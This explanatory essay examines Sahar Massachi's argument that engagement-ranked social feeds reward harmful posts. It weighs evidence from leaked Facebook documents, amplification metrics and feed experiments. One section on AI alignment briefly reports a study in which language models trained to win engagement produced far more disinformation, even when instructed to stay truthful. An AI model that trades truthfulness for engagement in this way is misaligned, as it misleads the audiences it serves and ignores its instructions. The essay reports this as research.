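# Sahar Massachi's argument against engagement-based ranking on social platforms

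## Who Sahar Massachi is and how an engagement-ranked feed works

Sahar Massachi is an American software engineer who worked on civic and election problems at Facebook between 2016 and 2019. He then co-founded the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members have done similar work inside social media companies. Since 2021 he has argued against engagement-based ranking, which many large platforms use to order their feeds. Software predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post (to like it, comment on it, share it or watch it) and puts the likeliest posts at the top. Massachi argues that this ordering keeps promoting harmful posts, since people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules. He contends that taking down bad posts one at a time cannot fix this while companies judge every change by growth and engagement.

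Massachi has seen internal experiments that outside researchers rarely see, but only at one company, Facebook. In *Governing the Social Media City* (2021), a talk at Harvard, he acknowledged that his time at Facebook had shaped what he was saying, and that he would have sounded different had he come from YouTube. He also credited Facebook with hiring, as far as he knew, more people for this work than any competitor.

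### From Facebook to the Integrity Institute

Massachi studied computer science at Brandeis University and ran fundraising data for Wikipedia before joining Facebook in early 2016. In The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 369*, a 2022 interview, he recalls telling a friend that he wanted the money, the skills, the contacts and a better résumé. He started on a growth team, where engineers try to draw people to the platform and keep them there. After about a year, he heard about the civic engagement team, which built tools for registering to vote and talking to elected officials, and moved to it. Everyone who joined that team swore an oath to do what was right for people, not for the company.

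After the 2016 US election and the scandal over Russian influence operations, the group started an election integrity team, which became known as civic integrity, and Massachi began working against political misinformation and hate speech. By his account in the Harvard talk, the team gradually shifted its effort from surface problems to how a social media platform produces them. The company also took a closer interest in the work, bureaucracy grew, and he felt he had less room to think.

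He left Facebook only partly out of disillusionment. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Web*, a profile in Brandeis University's alumni magazine, Facebook would not let him stay on the civic integrity team if he moved to the Boston area, where his partner had a fellowship. He moved anyway, worked for a few months on a database engine called Presto, and then quit.

In summer 2020 Massachi became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In January 2021 he and Jeff Allen, a data scientist who had been at Facebook over the same years, began planning the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people in their line of work. They incorporated it that September. Massachi complained to The Overhead Wire that the public argued about moderation and censorship in far more primitive terms than his colleagues used at work, and had no access to the better ones. By mid-2022 the Institute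 had over 70 active members with experience of more than 18 platforms. Each member affirms an oath, set out in the Institute's *Mission & Vision*, to put the public interest first and avoid partisanship.

In August 2023 Massachi also joined George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics (IDDP) as a fellow. One of his projects there was to assess the reports that platforms file under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. In *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* (2023), an IDDP interview marking his arrival, he said he expected companies to rely increasingly on AI to review posts and attackers to use it to get around the rules. He said the solution had to lie elsewhere, in what platforms reward.

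He stepped down from the Institute in 2024. *Sahar Massachi*, his career profile on The Org, gives the month as May. In his farewell letter, *A big announcement*, Massachi wrote that he wanted to support US democracy and elections in ways that the Institute's methods and positioning ruled out. He said he would stay on as an ordinary member and catch up on technology he had missed, including AI, which suggests that AI had played little part in his thinking until then. His current work is unclear. The Org lists only a long-standing fellowship and mentoring role at StartingBloc, a leadership programme, as current. He does not appear on the Integrity Institute's *About Us* page, which lists Alba Cruz-Hacker as chief executive and Allen as the research lead.

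### Where he makes the argument

Massachi makes his case against engagement ranking in five short, overlapping pieces; he never wrote a book or long paper on the subject. The first, his Harvard talk of 20 April 2021, is mostly about design and only secondarily about ranking. He reworked it into *How to save our social media by treating it like a city*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 December 2021. An interview about that essay followed on 10 February 2022 on Streetsblog California's *Talking Headways Podcast*, a programme for people interested in cities.

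Massachi discusses ranking most fully in a slide deck, *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, which he presented to a working group on 6 July 2022. The last piece, *Understand integrity work in social media companies to make them change*, deals with company metrics and began as a series of texts to a friend. It is undated, but its byline lists him as executive director, so he wrote it before he left the Institute.

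None of these should be taken as an official position of the whole profession. Integrity Institute's *What We're Thinking* page, which collects posts by members and staff, has a notice that the posts represent their authors' own views and not the Institute's. Massachi similarly warned in his talk that other integrity people might disagree with some of his ideas. In the slide deck, he claims a consensus among integrity professionals on a narrower point, that platforms should disclose how their ranking works in enough detail for an audit. His conclusions also state that ranking by engagement is harmful, but he doesn't label that a consensus view.

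### Integrity work and content moderation

Content moderation means judging individual posts or accounts against a platform's rules and removing, labelling or demoting the ones that fail. Policy staff write the rules, operations staff oversee the workforce, and moderators, often contract workers, apply the rules within seconds. Integrity work means stopping users from harming one another, mostly by changing the platform's systems and design. Massachi places it between ethics, which deals with harms that a company inflicts on its users, and security, which deals with harms that outsiders inflict on them.

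Massachi says that one person on social media can post the same hoax in 400 groups within an hour. Moderators must then decide whether each of up to 400 posts breaks a rule, while an integrity engineer asks why one account can post that often. Massachi argues that the rules and norms of ordinary life assume physical limits that are missing online. A propagandist in a real city has one voice, can stand in only one place, and needs forged papers and hard work to get a new identity, whereas a new account online takes a couple of minutes to create. He would therefore restore some limits through friction, which means adding a little time or effort to an easily abused action so that it is harder to repeat.

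Massachi argues against relying on moderators because they decide high-stakes questions with little context and no company can hire enough of them. He also argues that policy teams keep adding rules for edge cases, which makes the system more complicated every few months but not much better. He would still keep moderators. In an interview for New Public's *The case for integrity workers*, he compared them to police answering emergency calls and asked for many more detectives, who would spend two weeks tracing a ring of abusive accounts and then tell a product team which loophole to close.

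He also thinks integrity work avoids most of the fight over censorship. He told IDDP that integrity teams mostly debate behaviour and design, such as how much weight to give retweeting, rather than the merits of a particular post. A cap on posts per hour supports his point, since it works without anyone reading the posts. But an engineer who decides how much a retweet counts is also deciding whose posts spread, and that can matter more to a speaker than the removal of one post.

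The boundary is also not very clean in practice. The Integrity Institute counts content policy and operations specialists as integrity professionals and lists misinformation and hate speech among its issues, so its members include people whose work Massachi contrasts with his own. His preference for the word "integrity" reflects that contrast. In the Berkman Klein Center's *All Tech Is Human Library Podcast Series #15*, he objected that the more usual name, "trust and safety", suggests moderation and policy staff, whereas "integrity" suggests the soundness of a structure.

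### How a ranked feed works

The retweet weight is a setting in a ranking system, and such systems have a fairly standard design. Massachi breaks it into four steps.

1. **Inventory.** The system gathers every post that could appear in this user's feed. On almost all platforms this goes well beyond the accounts the user follows. Reshared posts, posts that friends have liked and public videos from strangers can all qualify, which is how a post gets far past its author's original audience.
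2. **Features.** The system then computes discrete pieces of data about the post and the user. Has this user liked the author's posts before? Do similar users like this one? Has it had any outside validation, from other sources on the internet? In an engagement-ranked feed, the individual user's history weighs heavily at this step.
3. **Model predictions.** Machine-learning models turn the features into probabilities. One model estimates the chance that the user will like the post, another the chance of a comment, another the chance of a share. Models can also estimate properties of the post itself, such as whether it is harmful or of high quality.
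4. **Final score.** The system combines the predictions into one number for each post, applies any further business rules, and sorts. In Massachi's illustration three posts end up with scores of 43.8, 28.2 and 8.7, and the user sees them in that order.

Massachi does not specify how the predictions combine. A simple and common way is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

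The sum covers every action the company has chosen to count. The models estimate the probabilities, which differ for every user and post. The company sets the weights, and so decides how much a comment is worth relative to a like.

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment or share has a weight of 5, and two posts compete for the top of one person's feed.

| | P(like), weight 1 | P(comment), weight 5 | P(share), weight 5 | Score |
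|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Angry post | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

The calm post scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. The angry post scores 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.46 and ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it. If a thousand people with these probabilities saw both posts, the calm one would get about 100 likes and 10 comments, and the angry one about 60 likes and 50 comments.

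The angry post would still lead, by 0.14 to 0.12, if every action counted 1. The calm post leads only when comments and shares count for less than two-thirds of a like. At a weight of one half, it wins by 0.11 to 0.10. The angry post's advantage therefore starts with how people behave, and the weights of 5 widen it. The sum is also the same whatever people's reasons for commenting, so a reply that corrects a false claim adds as much as a reply that supports it.

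A company can add terms unrelated to engagement. Suppose a further model predicts a 0.02 chance that the calm post is harmful and a 0.40 chance that the angry one is, and the company gives that prediction a weight of −1. The scores become 0.18 and 0.06, and the calm post moves to the top. "Engagement-based" is therefore a matter of degree. It describes a feed in which the engagement terms mostly determine the order, while quality-based ranking relies mainly on estimates of a post's quality and relevance against published criteria. The people who set the weights decide where a feed falls between the two, and their company judges every change by its top-line metrics, a few company-wide numbers.

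How closely real platforms fit this picture is hard to check from outside. For the 2022 deck, Massachi collected what the public then knew about four of them:

| Platform | What the ranking predicted | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Likes, reactions, comments, reshares | *Wall Street Journal*, 2021 |
| TikTok | Likes, comments, plays, longer watching | *New York Times*, 2021 |
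| Twitter | What is "interesting and engaging" | Company engineering blog, 2017 |
| YouTube | Clicks, watch time, survey answers | Google blog, 2019 |

He puts all four under predicted engagement. YouTube fits least well, because a survey answer, unlike a click, records what a viewer thought of a video. The two most detailed entries for engagement come from newspapers, and Twitter's own description is too vague to test. The list gives no weights, and the example above shows how much they can matter. The list is good evidence that the companies Massachi was criticising ranked largely by predicted engagement, but weak evidence about their feeds now, since even its newest entries date from 2021.

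## Massachi's case that optimizing for engagement rewards harm

How much harm an engagement-ranked feed does depends on what people engage with. Massachi's evidence on that point comes from the head of his old company. On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a long note called *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. It included a chart in which engagement climbs as a post gets closer to what Facebook prohibits. The Integrity Institute calls this pattern the engagement problem, and Massachi built his 2022 slides around it. His argument has four steps:

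1. People engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.
2. Ranking systems learn from past engagement, so their predictions should follow what people actually do.
3. Posts with high predicted engagement are therefore more likely to be harmful, and harmful posts rise in the feed.
4. Whatever a user engages with feeds the next round of predictions. Someone who engages with borderline posts gets more of them, and more extreme ones. This is the "rabbit hole".

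The first step rests largely on Zuckerberg's word. In the note, which Facebook (2020) later emailed to Dutch officials, he wrote that the company's research found the pattern wherever it drew the line on what to allow, and in almost every category of content. His examples were photos just short of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech. He gave no figures for the size of the effect. Still, the admission was awkward for the head of an engagement-ranked platform, and he had little reason to make it up. He presented the pattern as a natural human habit, familiar from cable news and tabloids. Massachi agrees that the habit is old and compares it to drivers slowing down to look at a crash, but adds that social media connects people to bad actors and has few or no human editors.

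The second step is close to true by design, since a company whose models predicted engagement badly would fix them.

The third claim does not follow from the first two alone. Zuckerberg's chart shows how much engagement a post gets, on average, at a given distance from the line, but the effect on a feed depends on how likely a high-scoring post is to be harmful. If 20 of 1,000 hypothetical posts are borderline, and 10% of the ordinary posts and 30% of the borderline ones get a high score, the top group will contain 98 ordinary posts and 6 borderline ones. The ranking has nearly tripled the share of borderline posts, from 2% of the total to 5.8% of the top group, but the other 94% of the top group is fine. Massachi's claim that "bad content rises to the top" can therefore hold as a tendency even when most of the content at the top is not bad.

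The fourth step is the weakest. A feedback loop by itself gives people more of what they already engage with. The posts become more extreme only if each user also responds more strongly to a slightly more extreme version of the same thing, and an average across all users does not establish that. Massachi's only source for the rabbit hole is a *New York Times* series of that name.

### A chart that platforms could publish

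Massachi proposes a way to test the third step. He says a company can measure what percentage of posts are harmful, even though nobody can measure how near a post is to the line. He therefore redraws Zuckerberg's chart with predicted engagement on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful content on the vertical axis. If the curve rises, harmful posts are being ranked higher. His own chart is a sketch, but he points out that every platform could publish one based on real data.

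Someone would still have to decide which posts count as harmful, and Massachi would like platforms to rely less on that kind of judgement. But labelling a random sample is far easier than policing a whole platform. The chart would also be more useful with two curves, one plotted against the raw engagement predictions and the other against the final score after the company's demotions. The gap between them would roughly measure how much the demotions achieve.

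### The gravity well

Massachi argues that when platforms ban harmful posts, they leave the reward for them in place. On The Overhead Wire's podcast, he compared a feed to a lead weight on a rubber sheet, which makes a well that everything nearby rolls into. The behaviour that gets the most engagement is at the bottom. Banning that behaviour is like putting a barricade on the slope, and people find a way round it because the slope is still there. He also thinks the ban raises the rewards for anyone who gets past it. In his *MIT Technology Review* essay, Massachi called after-the-fact punishment "doomed to fail" in a system where worse behaviour is rewarded more.

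There is some evidence that people who post for a living adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that publishers and political parties then shifted their posts towards outrage. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that a post that had people arguing about race did well while videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so it had its own reasons to complain.

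Massachi goes too far when he says that users will find a way round any specific restriction. In his Harvard talk, he called email spam a more or less solved problem, and spammers still have every reason to send it. He told The Overhead Wire that the solution was in effect a tax on bulk senders. A tax does change incentives, but a spam filter is surely a specific restriction.

The remedy Zuckerberg proposed in the same note as the chart is a harder case for Massachi. Zuckerberg said that moving the line would not fix the underlying incentive because the same pattern would appear at the new line, which is also Massachi's point. He wanted instead to train AI systems to recognise borderline posts and show each one to fewer people the closer it came to the line. Anyone who wanted a large audience would then do best to stay well away from it. The posts would stay up, and users could choose to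 see them. On a press call that day, according to the transcript from Facebook (2018), he said the company was rebuilding both the News Feed and its recommendations of groups and pages to work this way.

This approach reverses the incentive, as Massachi asks, rather than blocking content. Zuckerberg also implied that it had already worked on near-nude photos, which he said got more engagement before Facebook changed how it distributed them.

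The remedy works only if the penalty outweighs the extra engagement. If borderline posts score three times as high as ordinary ones, halving their scores still leaves them 50% ahead. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* report on leaked documents, says Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top. Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019 which found that even a 90% cut could fail because the ranking had amplified some posts hundreds of times. For example, a post boosted 300-fold would still be 30 times ahead after such a cut.

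Facebook could have fixed those failures of arithmetic by capping the scores or making the penalties much larger, so a defender of Zuckerberg can fairly say that the penalties were just too small. Detection is a more serious problem. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on in late 2018, it found only 52% before a user reported it, and on some types of content its reviewers got more than one decision in ten wrong. Borderline posts are even harder to detect because they break no rule. Facebook can't demote a post that its software misses, and people who want reach will learn what it misses. Language models now read context far better than the software of 2018, so this objection has probably weakened, but a smaller version of Massachi's gravity well remains.

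### Why integrity changes wear away

The October 2019 report raised the concern that the feed was turning into "an arms race", with teams writing code at cross purposes. Massachi's explanation is that the incentive to increase engagement influences the people who build the platform too.

Before a team launches a change, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing the results with those of a group that keeps the old one. Each team has its own measures alongside the company's top-line metrics, which according to Massachi mostly track growth and engagement. Engineers adjust a setting slightly and keep the change if the numbers go up. This is hill-climbing, a search that takes any step upwards until none is left, at which point every change lowers the numbers. An integrity team makes changes for reasons other than growth, so on a heavily optimised platform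 they will almost always reduce it. Every other team can then gain by recovering the lost growth.

A hypothetical sequence of four tests shows how this could happen. Engagement starts at 100, and harmful posts get 2.0% of all views, a share that only the integrity team watches.

| Change | Engagement afterwards | Harmful views afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking team gives comments more weight | 100.8 | 2.4% |
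| Integrity team adds an extra tap before resharing | 99.8 | 1.7% |
| Design team adds a quick-share button | 100.4 | 2.1% |
| Notifications team alerts people when a friend shares something | 100.9 | 2.4% |

The company launches all four. Three pass easily, while the integrity team has to fight for its extra tap. Harmful views end up back at 2.4%, although nobody removed the tap or meant to undo its effect. The design team saw that people were resharing less and gave them a faster way to do it.

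The leaked documents support part of this account. According to Bloomberg News, integrity staff faced high barriers to launching anything and had to explain any effect on growth and engagement. They proposed demoting "deep reshares", posts that reach people through someone with no connection to the original author. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, said Facebook rejected the proposal because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. A Facebook spokesman said the company did use the measure, but sparingly, because it also affects harmless posts. This evidence covers only changes that Facebook blocked or limited. Massachi's claim that other teams unknowingly undo changes after launch rests mostly on his own experience.

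Massachi does not mention a more hopeful implication of the hill, which is that small moves away from the peak lose little engagement. The top of a smooth hill is nearly flat, and losses near the peak grow roughly with the square of the distance from it. If moving a setting one notch from the value that maximises engagement lowers engagement by 0.1%, two notches lower it by about 0.4% and four by about 1.6%. Nobody has tuned the setting to maximise harm, so harm is probably not at its own peak there, and it might fall by 3%, 6% and 12% over the same moves. The first notch therefore reduces harm the most for the engagement lost, and other teams have little to gain by reversing it.

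Facebook's ranking had counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab reports that when the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Massachi acknowledges that integrity changes don't always have to reduce growth. But this one took years of internal pressure, which fits his picture of a company that resists such changes.

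He also thinks that toxicity hurts platforms in the long run. He told The Overhead Wire that bullying looks good on short-term metrics, but eventually only the bullies and trolls are left, and no company wants that. He offered this tentatively, and experiments so far suggest the opposite. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer than people with unranked ones. But such experiments compare users of the same platform at the same time, so they would not detect a decline that drove both groups away.

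### The comparison with AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people want. One of their central worries is the misspecified objective, a measurable goal that differs from what the designers, or the people affected, want. Massachi comes close to this idea once, in his post on company metrics, where he calls tuning a platform a slower version of what machine learning does. He doesn't develop the comparison there or in his other four pieces.

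His colleagues have made the link to AI more openly. Shiffman's *Feed Ranking and Social Harms* is almost the same presentation, subtitled "A Trustworthy AI Problem", though her slides contain no alignment theory either. The Integrity Institute also argues that integrity workers have faced many of the obstacles to safe AI for years.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalised this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things, but the optimiser's goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the optimiser can increase what its goal includes only by taking resources from what it leaves out. They proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing such a goal indefinitely makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. A feed's goal might include comments and shares but leave out accuracy,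 or whether people were glad to have read a post. The proof assumes a trade-off, but Facebook apparently faced none when it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

Batu El and James Zou ran a more direct experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training language models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and the problem appeared even when the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. These models resemble people learning what to post more than they resemble a ranking system, so the result bears mainly on the gravity well. Real audiences may also react differently from simulated ones.

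The parallel with alignment is weaker because engagement serves Facebook's interests. In the standard alignment story, designers specify the wrong goal by mistake and would correct it if they noticed. Facebook, however, makes money by showing adverts to people who stay on the platform. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports on an experiment with a browser extension that hid toxic posts, and warns that platforms which did the same would lose engagement. It also cautions against treating changes in engagement as changes in welfare. Engagement may therefore be the right objective for the company and the wrong one for the public. Given this conflict of interest, developing a more accurate measure of welfare would not by itself give the company a reason to use it.

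Massachi seems to see it this way too. When someone at his Harvard talk asked whether a profit-making platform could ever have the right incentives, he compared the problem to pollution, where the state can make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

Some of the problem is still error by the companies. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's users consistently told the company that clickbait and misinformation made its services worse, even though they engaged with both. The Twitter experiment in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. If Massachi is right about the long run, engagement is a poor objective even for shareholders. A company has its own reasons to correct such a mistake once someone demonstrates it, but much less reason to give up profitable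 engagement. To change that, Massachi looks to pressure from the public, employees, advertisers or lawmakers.

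## Does engagement ranking amplify harmful content?

Massachi's case depends on three independent claims: that harmful posts draw more engagement, that ranking spreads them further than they would otherwise go, and that users are worse off as a result. The Integrity Institute's own measurements mainly concern the first claim, while outside researchers have done most of the work on the second.

### How much engagement misinformation gets

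Before the US midterm elections of 2022, Allen, in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, tried to measure how much extra engagement people get for posting something false. He collected posts that fact checkers had judged to be misinformation and compared each one with its author's usual results. He called the ratio the Misinformation Amplification Factor (MAF):

MAF = engagement on the false post ÷ average engagement on the author's earlier posts

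The baseline covers the author's posts from the previous two weeks, or the previous 15 posts if the author posted little in that time. A post with 1,000 engagements from someone who usually gets 100 has a MAF of 10. The MAF compares each post with the same author's baseline, so having millions of followers doesn't by itself give a celebrity's false post a high score.

Allen then averaged each platform's MAFs on a logarithmic scale, since a few posts get far more engagement than the rest. On that scale, MAFs of 10 and 1,000 average to 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

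| Platform | Average MAF | 90% interval | What counted as engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | Likes, comments |
| Facebook | 4.2 | 3.5–5.0 | Reactions, comments, shares |
| YouTube | 6.1 | 3.3–12 | Views |
| TikTok | 29 | 9.5–91 | Views |
| Twitter | 35 | 25–51 | Likes, replies, retweets |

False claims about voting and election integrity were amplified less. Allen's follow-up, *Misinformation Amplification Analysis in the US Midterm Elections*, put their MAF at 3.0 on Facebook (1.6–5.6), 2.0 on Instagram (1.3–3.0) and 6.6 on Twitter (3.0–14). Only Twitter's figure was clearly below the platform's overall MAF, which was 32 by then. Twitter may have had safeguards that worked, or the claims may not have caught on yet. But the 6.6 is probably too low, because some of the most popular claims came from accounts that no longer existed, and Allen could not calculate a baseline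 for them.

The main weakness of the MAF is how posts are chosen. Fact checkers are more likely to notice a post that has already spread. Suppose an author's posts get 10 engagements nine times out of ten and 910 the tenth time, whether or not they are true, for an average of 100. If fact checkers notice only the posts that get 910, this author's MAF is 9.1, even though lying gained the author nothing. If they picked posts at random, they would mostly record 0.1, and the logarithmic average would be about 0.16. A MAF of 1 is therefore not a neutral result, and the selection of posts can push the MAF far in either direction.

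A better comparison would be with posts that fact checkers had investigated and found to be true. Allen labelled such posts too, but his write-up gives no MAF for them.

Allen acknowledged the selection problem, writing that the MAF shows what to expect from "a well crafted lie", not from every false post. Fact checkers sometimes search for further copies of a claim, and he checked his findings against those copies alone. He also compared Facebook and Twitter using only claims that appeared on both, and the gap between them hardly changed. This is good evidence that the gap is real, but weaker evidence of the size of either platform's MAF. He also found that organisations that had checked more Facebook posts, and so had probably looked beyond the viral ones, recorded slightly lower MAFs.

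Facebook and Twitter are also the fairest pair to compare, because they define engagement similarly. TikTok's figure includes views, and people watch far more videos than they comment on.

Even a perfect sample would not show whether a false post did well because the ranking favoured it, because it was easy to reshare, or because people liked it. Allen attributes Twitter's high figure mostly to the retweet button, which takes a tap and a confirmation, while sharing on Facebook takes more steps. That explanation concerns resharing more than ranking. His best clue about ranking is that videos on Facebook, which the company distributes largely through engagement-focused recommendations, had a MAF of 14, but that may be because video audiences vary more from post to post.

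Other evidence on engagement doesn't depend on fact checkers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, cites a 2019 internal Facebook analysis, also by Allen. That analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. This is close to the chart Massachi wants platforms to publish, except that it measures low quality instead of harm.

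The browser-extension experiment described in ProMarket adds causal evidence. For six weeks in 2022, the extension hid toxic posts from a random group among 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. That group's engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations (a measure of how much users vary), and they spent about 9% less time on Facebook. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The effect on total engagement is small, but it is in the direction that Massachi and Zuckerberg's chart predicts.

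### What ranking adds

Correlations between hostility and engagement can't show how much ranking amplifies hostile posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that Facebook and Twitter posts about the opposing political side got about twice as many shares as posts about the poster's own side. They acknowledged that they could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms had amplified the hostility. People might also see hostile posts because they choose to follow angry accounts.

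Smitha Milli and five colleagues studied whether engagement ranking amplifies divisive content in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user. As a baseline, they took the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

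The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be more hostile than a randomly chosen comparison tweet about 57% of the time. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD, so the ranked tweet would be angrier about 70% of the time. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD). GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it labelled the same tweets.

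This Twitter audit is the best evidence for Massachi's claim that ranking itself has an effect, because it holds constant which accounts each person follows. It covers only one platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Most angry political tweets break no rules, so the audit provides little evidence about hate speech or hoaxes.

Turning ranking off made some things worse on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On Facebook, users also saw less incivility. Cunningham and colleagues also cite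 a long-running Twitter experiment in which users without ranking saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets.

The ranked feeds in both experiments used quality signals as well as engagement, so these results are weaker evidence against Massachi's argument than they appear. Suppose untrustworthy sources get 2.0% of views in Facebook's normal feed and 3.4% in a chronological one. If a feed ranked by engagement alone gave them 5%, the quality signals would be offsetting harm caused by engagement ranking. If it gave them 3%, engagement ranking would be slightly better than no ranking. We can't tell which is true from the experiment because nobody received that feed. A chronological feed is also biased, since it favours whoever posts most often.

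Together, the experiments suggest that ranked feeds contain less of what companies try to demote, such as abuse and posts from untrustworthy sources, and more of what they mostly leave alone, such as anger and incivility. That fits Massachi's view that ranking for engagement increases harmful content while integrity work reduces it. It also suggests that demotion works better than he tends to acknowledge.

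More recent work on X (formerly Twitter) complicates the use of chronological feeds as a baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The ranked feed had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. It also had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones.

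People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the right in their views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way did not change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranking leads people to follow conservative activists, and that they keep following them after turning it off. The two groups may also differ, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

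Being conservative doesn't make a post harmful, and a political tilt might reflect an owner's preferences more than engagement. But if ranking changes whom people follow, it also influences what appears in their chronological feeds. Comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds, including the Twitter audit, would then understate ranking's effects.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why ranking might choose posts that people don't endorse. They asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts from accounts those users followed. The values in these posts matched users' own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated slightly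 negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies contribute to the amplification. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post could therefore bring a user more posts like it. The same mechanism put the angry post first in the worked example of a ranked feed, but the evidence for it here is thin, because the data on users' own engagement came from 149 people and the researchers have not tested the mechanism causally.

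Some evidence also supports a weak version of the rabbit hole. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics community, where moving a post from second place to first increased its comments by 43.6%. He then modelled a feed that ranked posts purely to get the most comments from each user. In this model, people who usually engaged with credible publishers kept seeing them, while people who engaged with less credible ones saw even more of those. This suggests that engagement ranking mostly harms a minority who already like poor sources, which an average across all users would largely miss. However, the feed was only simulated, and the results don't show anyone moving to steadily more extreme material. Milli and colleagues note that later research on YouTube found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links.

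### Whether users are worse off

The best argument for engagement ranking is that people use ranked feeds more. In the 2020 experiment, users on chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, on average, over three months. Twitter users without ranking saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, says company leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. He thinks they would usually give up a lot of engagement for a little more retention. If ranking gave people what they disliked, they should eventually leave, but the long experiments show the opposite.

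People may return to a platform out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention doesn't prove they are better off. When asked directly in the Twitter audit, users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, and rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's 20 or so tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than Twitter's ranking did. But hostility fell mainly because tweets attacking the user's own side disappeared. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common, and users saw less from their opponents. Most of this problem went away when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The exercise is a rough guide to what a platform could do with thousands of tweets, since it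 used only about 20 per user, half of them picked for engagement.

Cunningham's explanation is that "harmful content" covers two kinds of material that affect a company's business differently. Clickbait, spam and scams get clicks but put people off in the long run, so a company gains by demoting them. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham says that "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks, tends to keep people on a platform, and that companies have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about it when asked. Companies still don't want it, because it upsets advertisers, politicians and employees. But they also fear criticism for removing it, so they prefer to demote it indirectly, through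 other signals that correlate with it.

A user may be happy with a post that hurts somebody else, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that better measures of satisfaction will fix the feed. It also weakens Massachi's hope that toxicity is bad for business in the long run, which seems true of spam but doubtful for hate speech.

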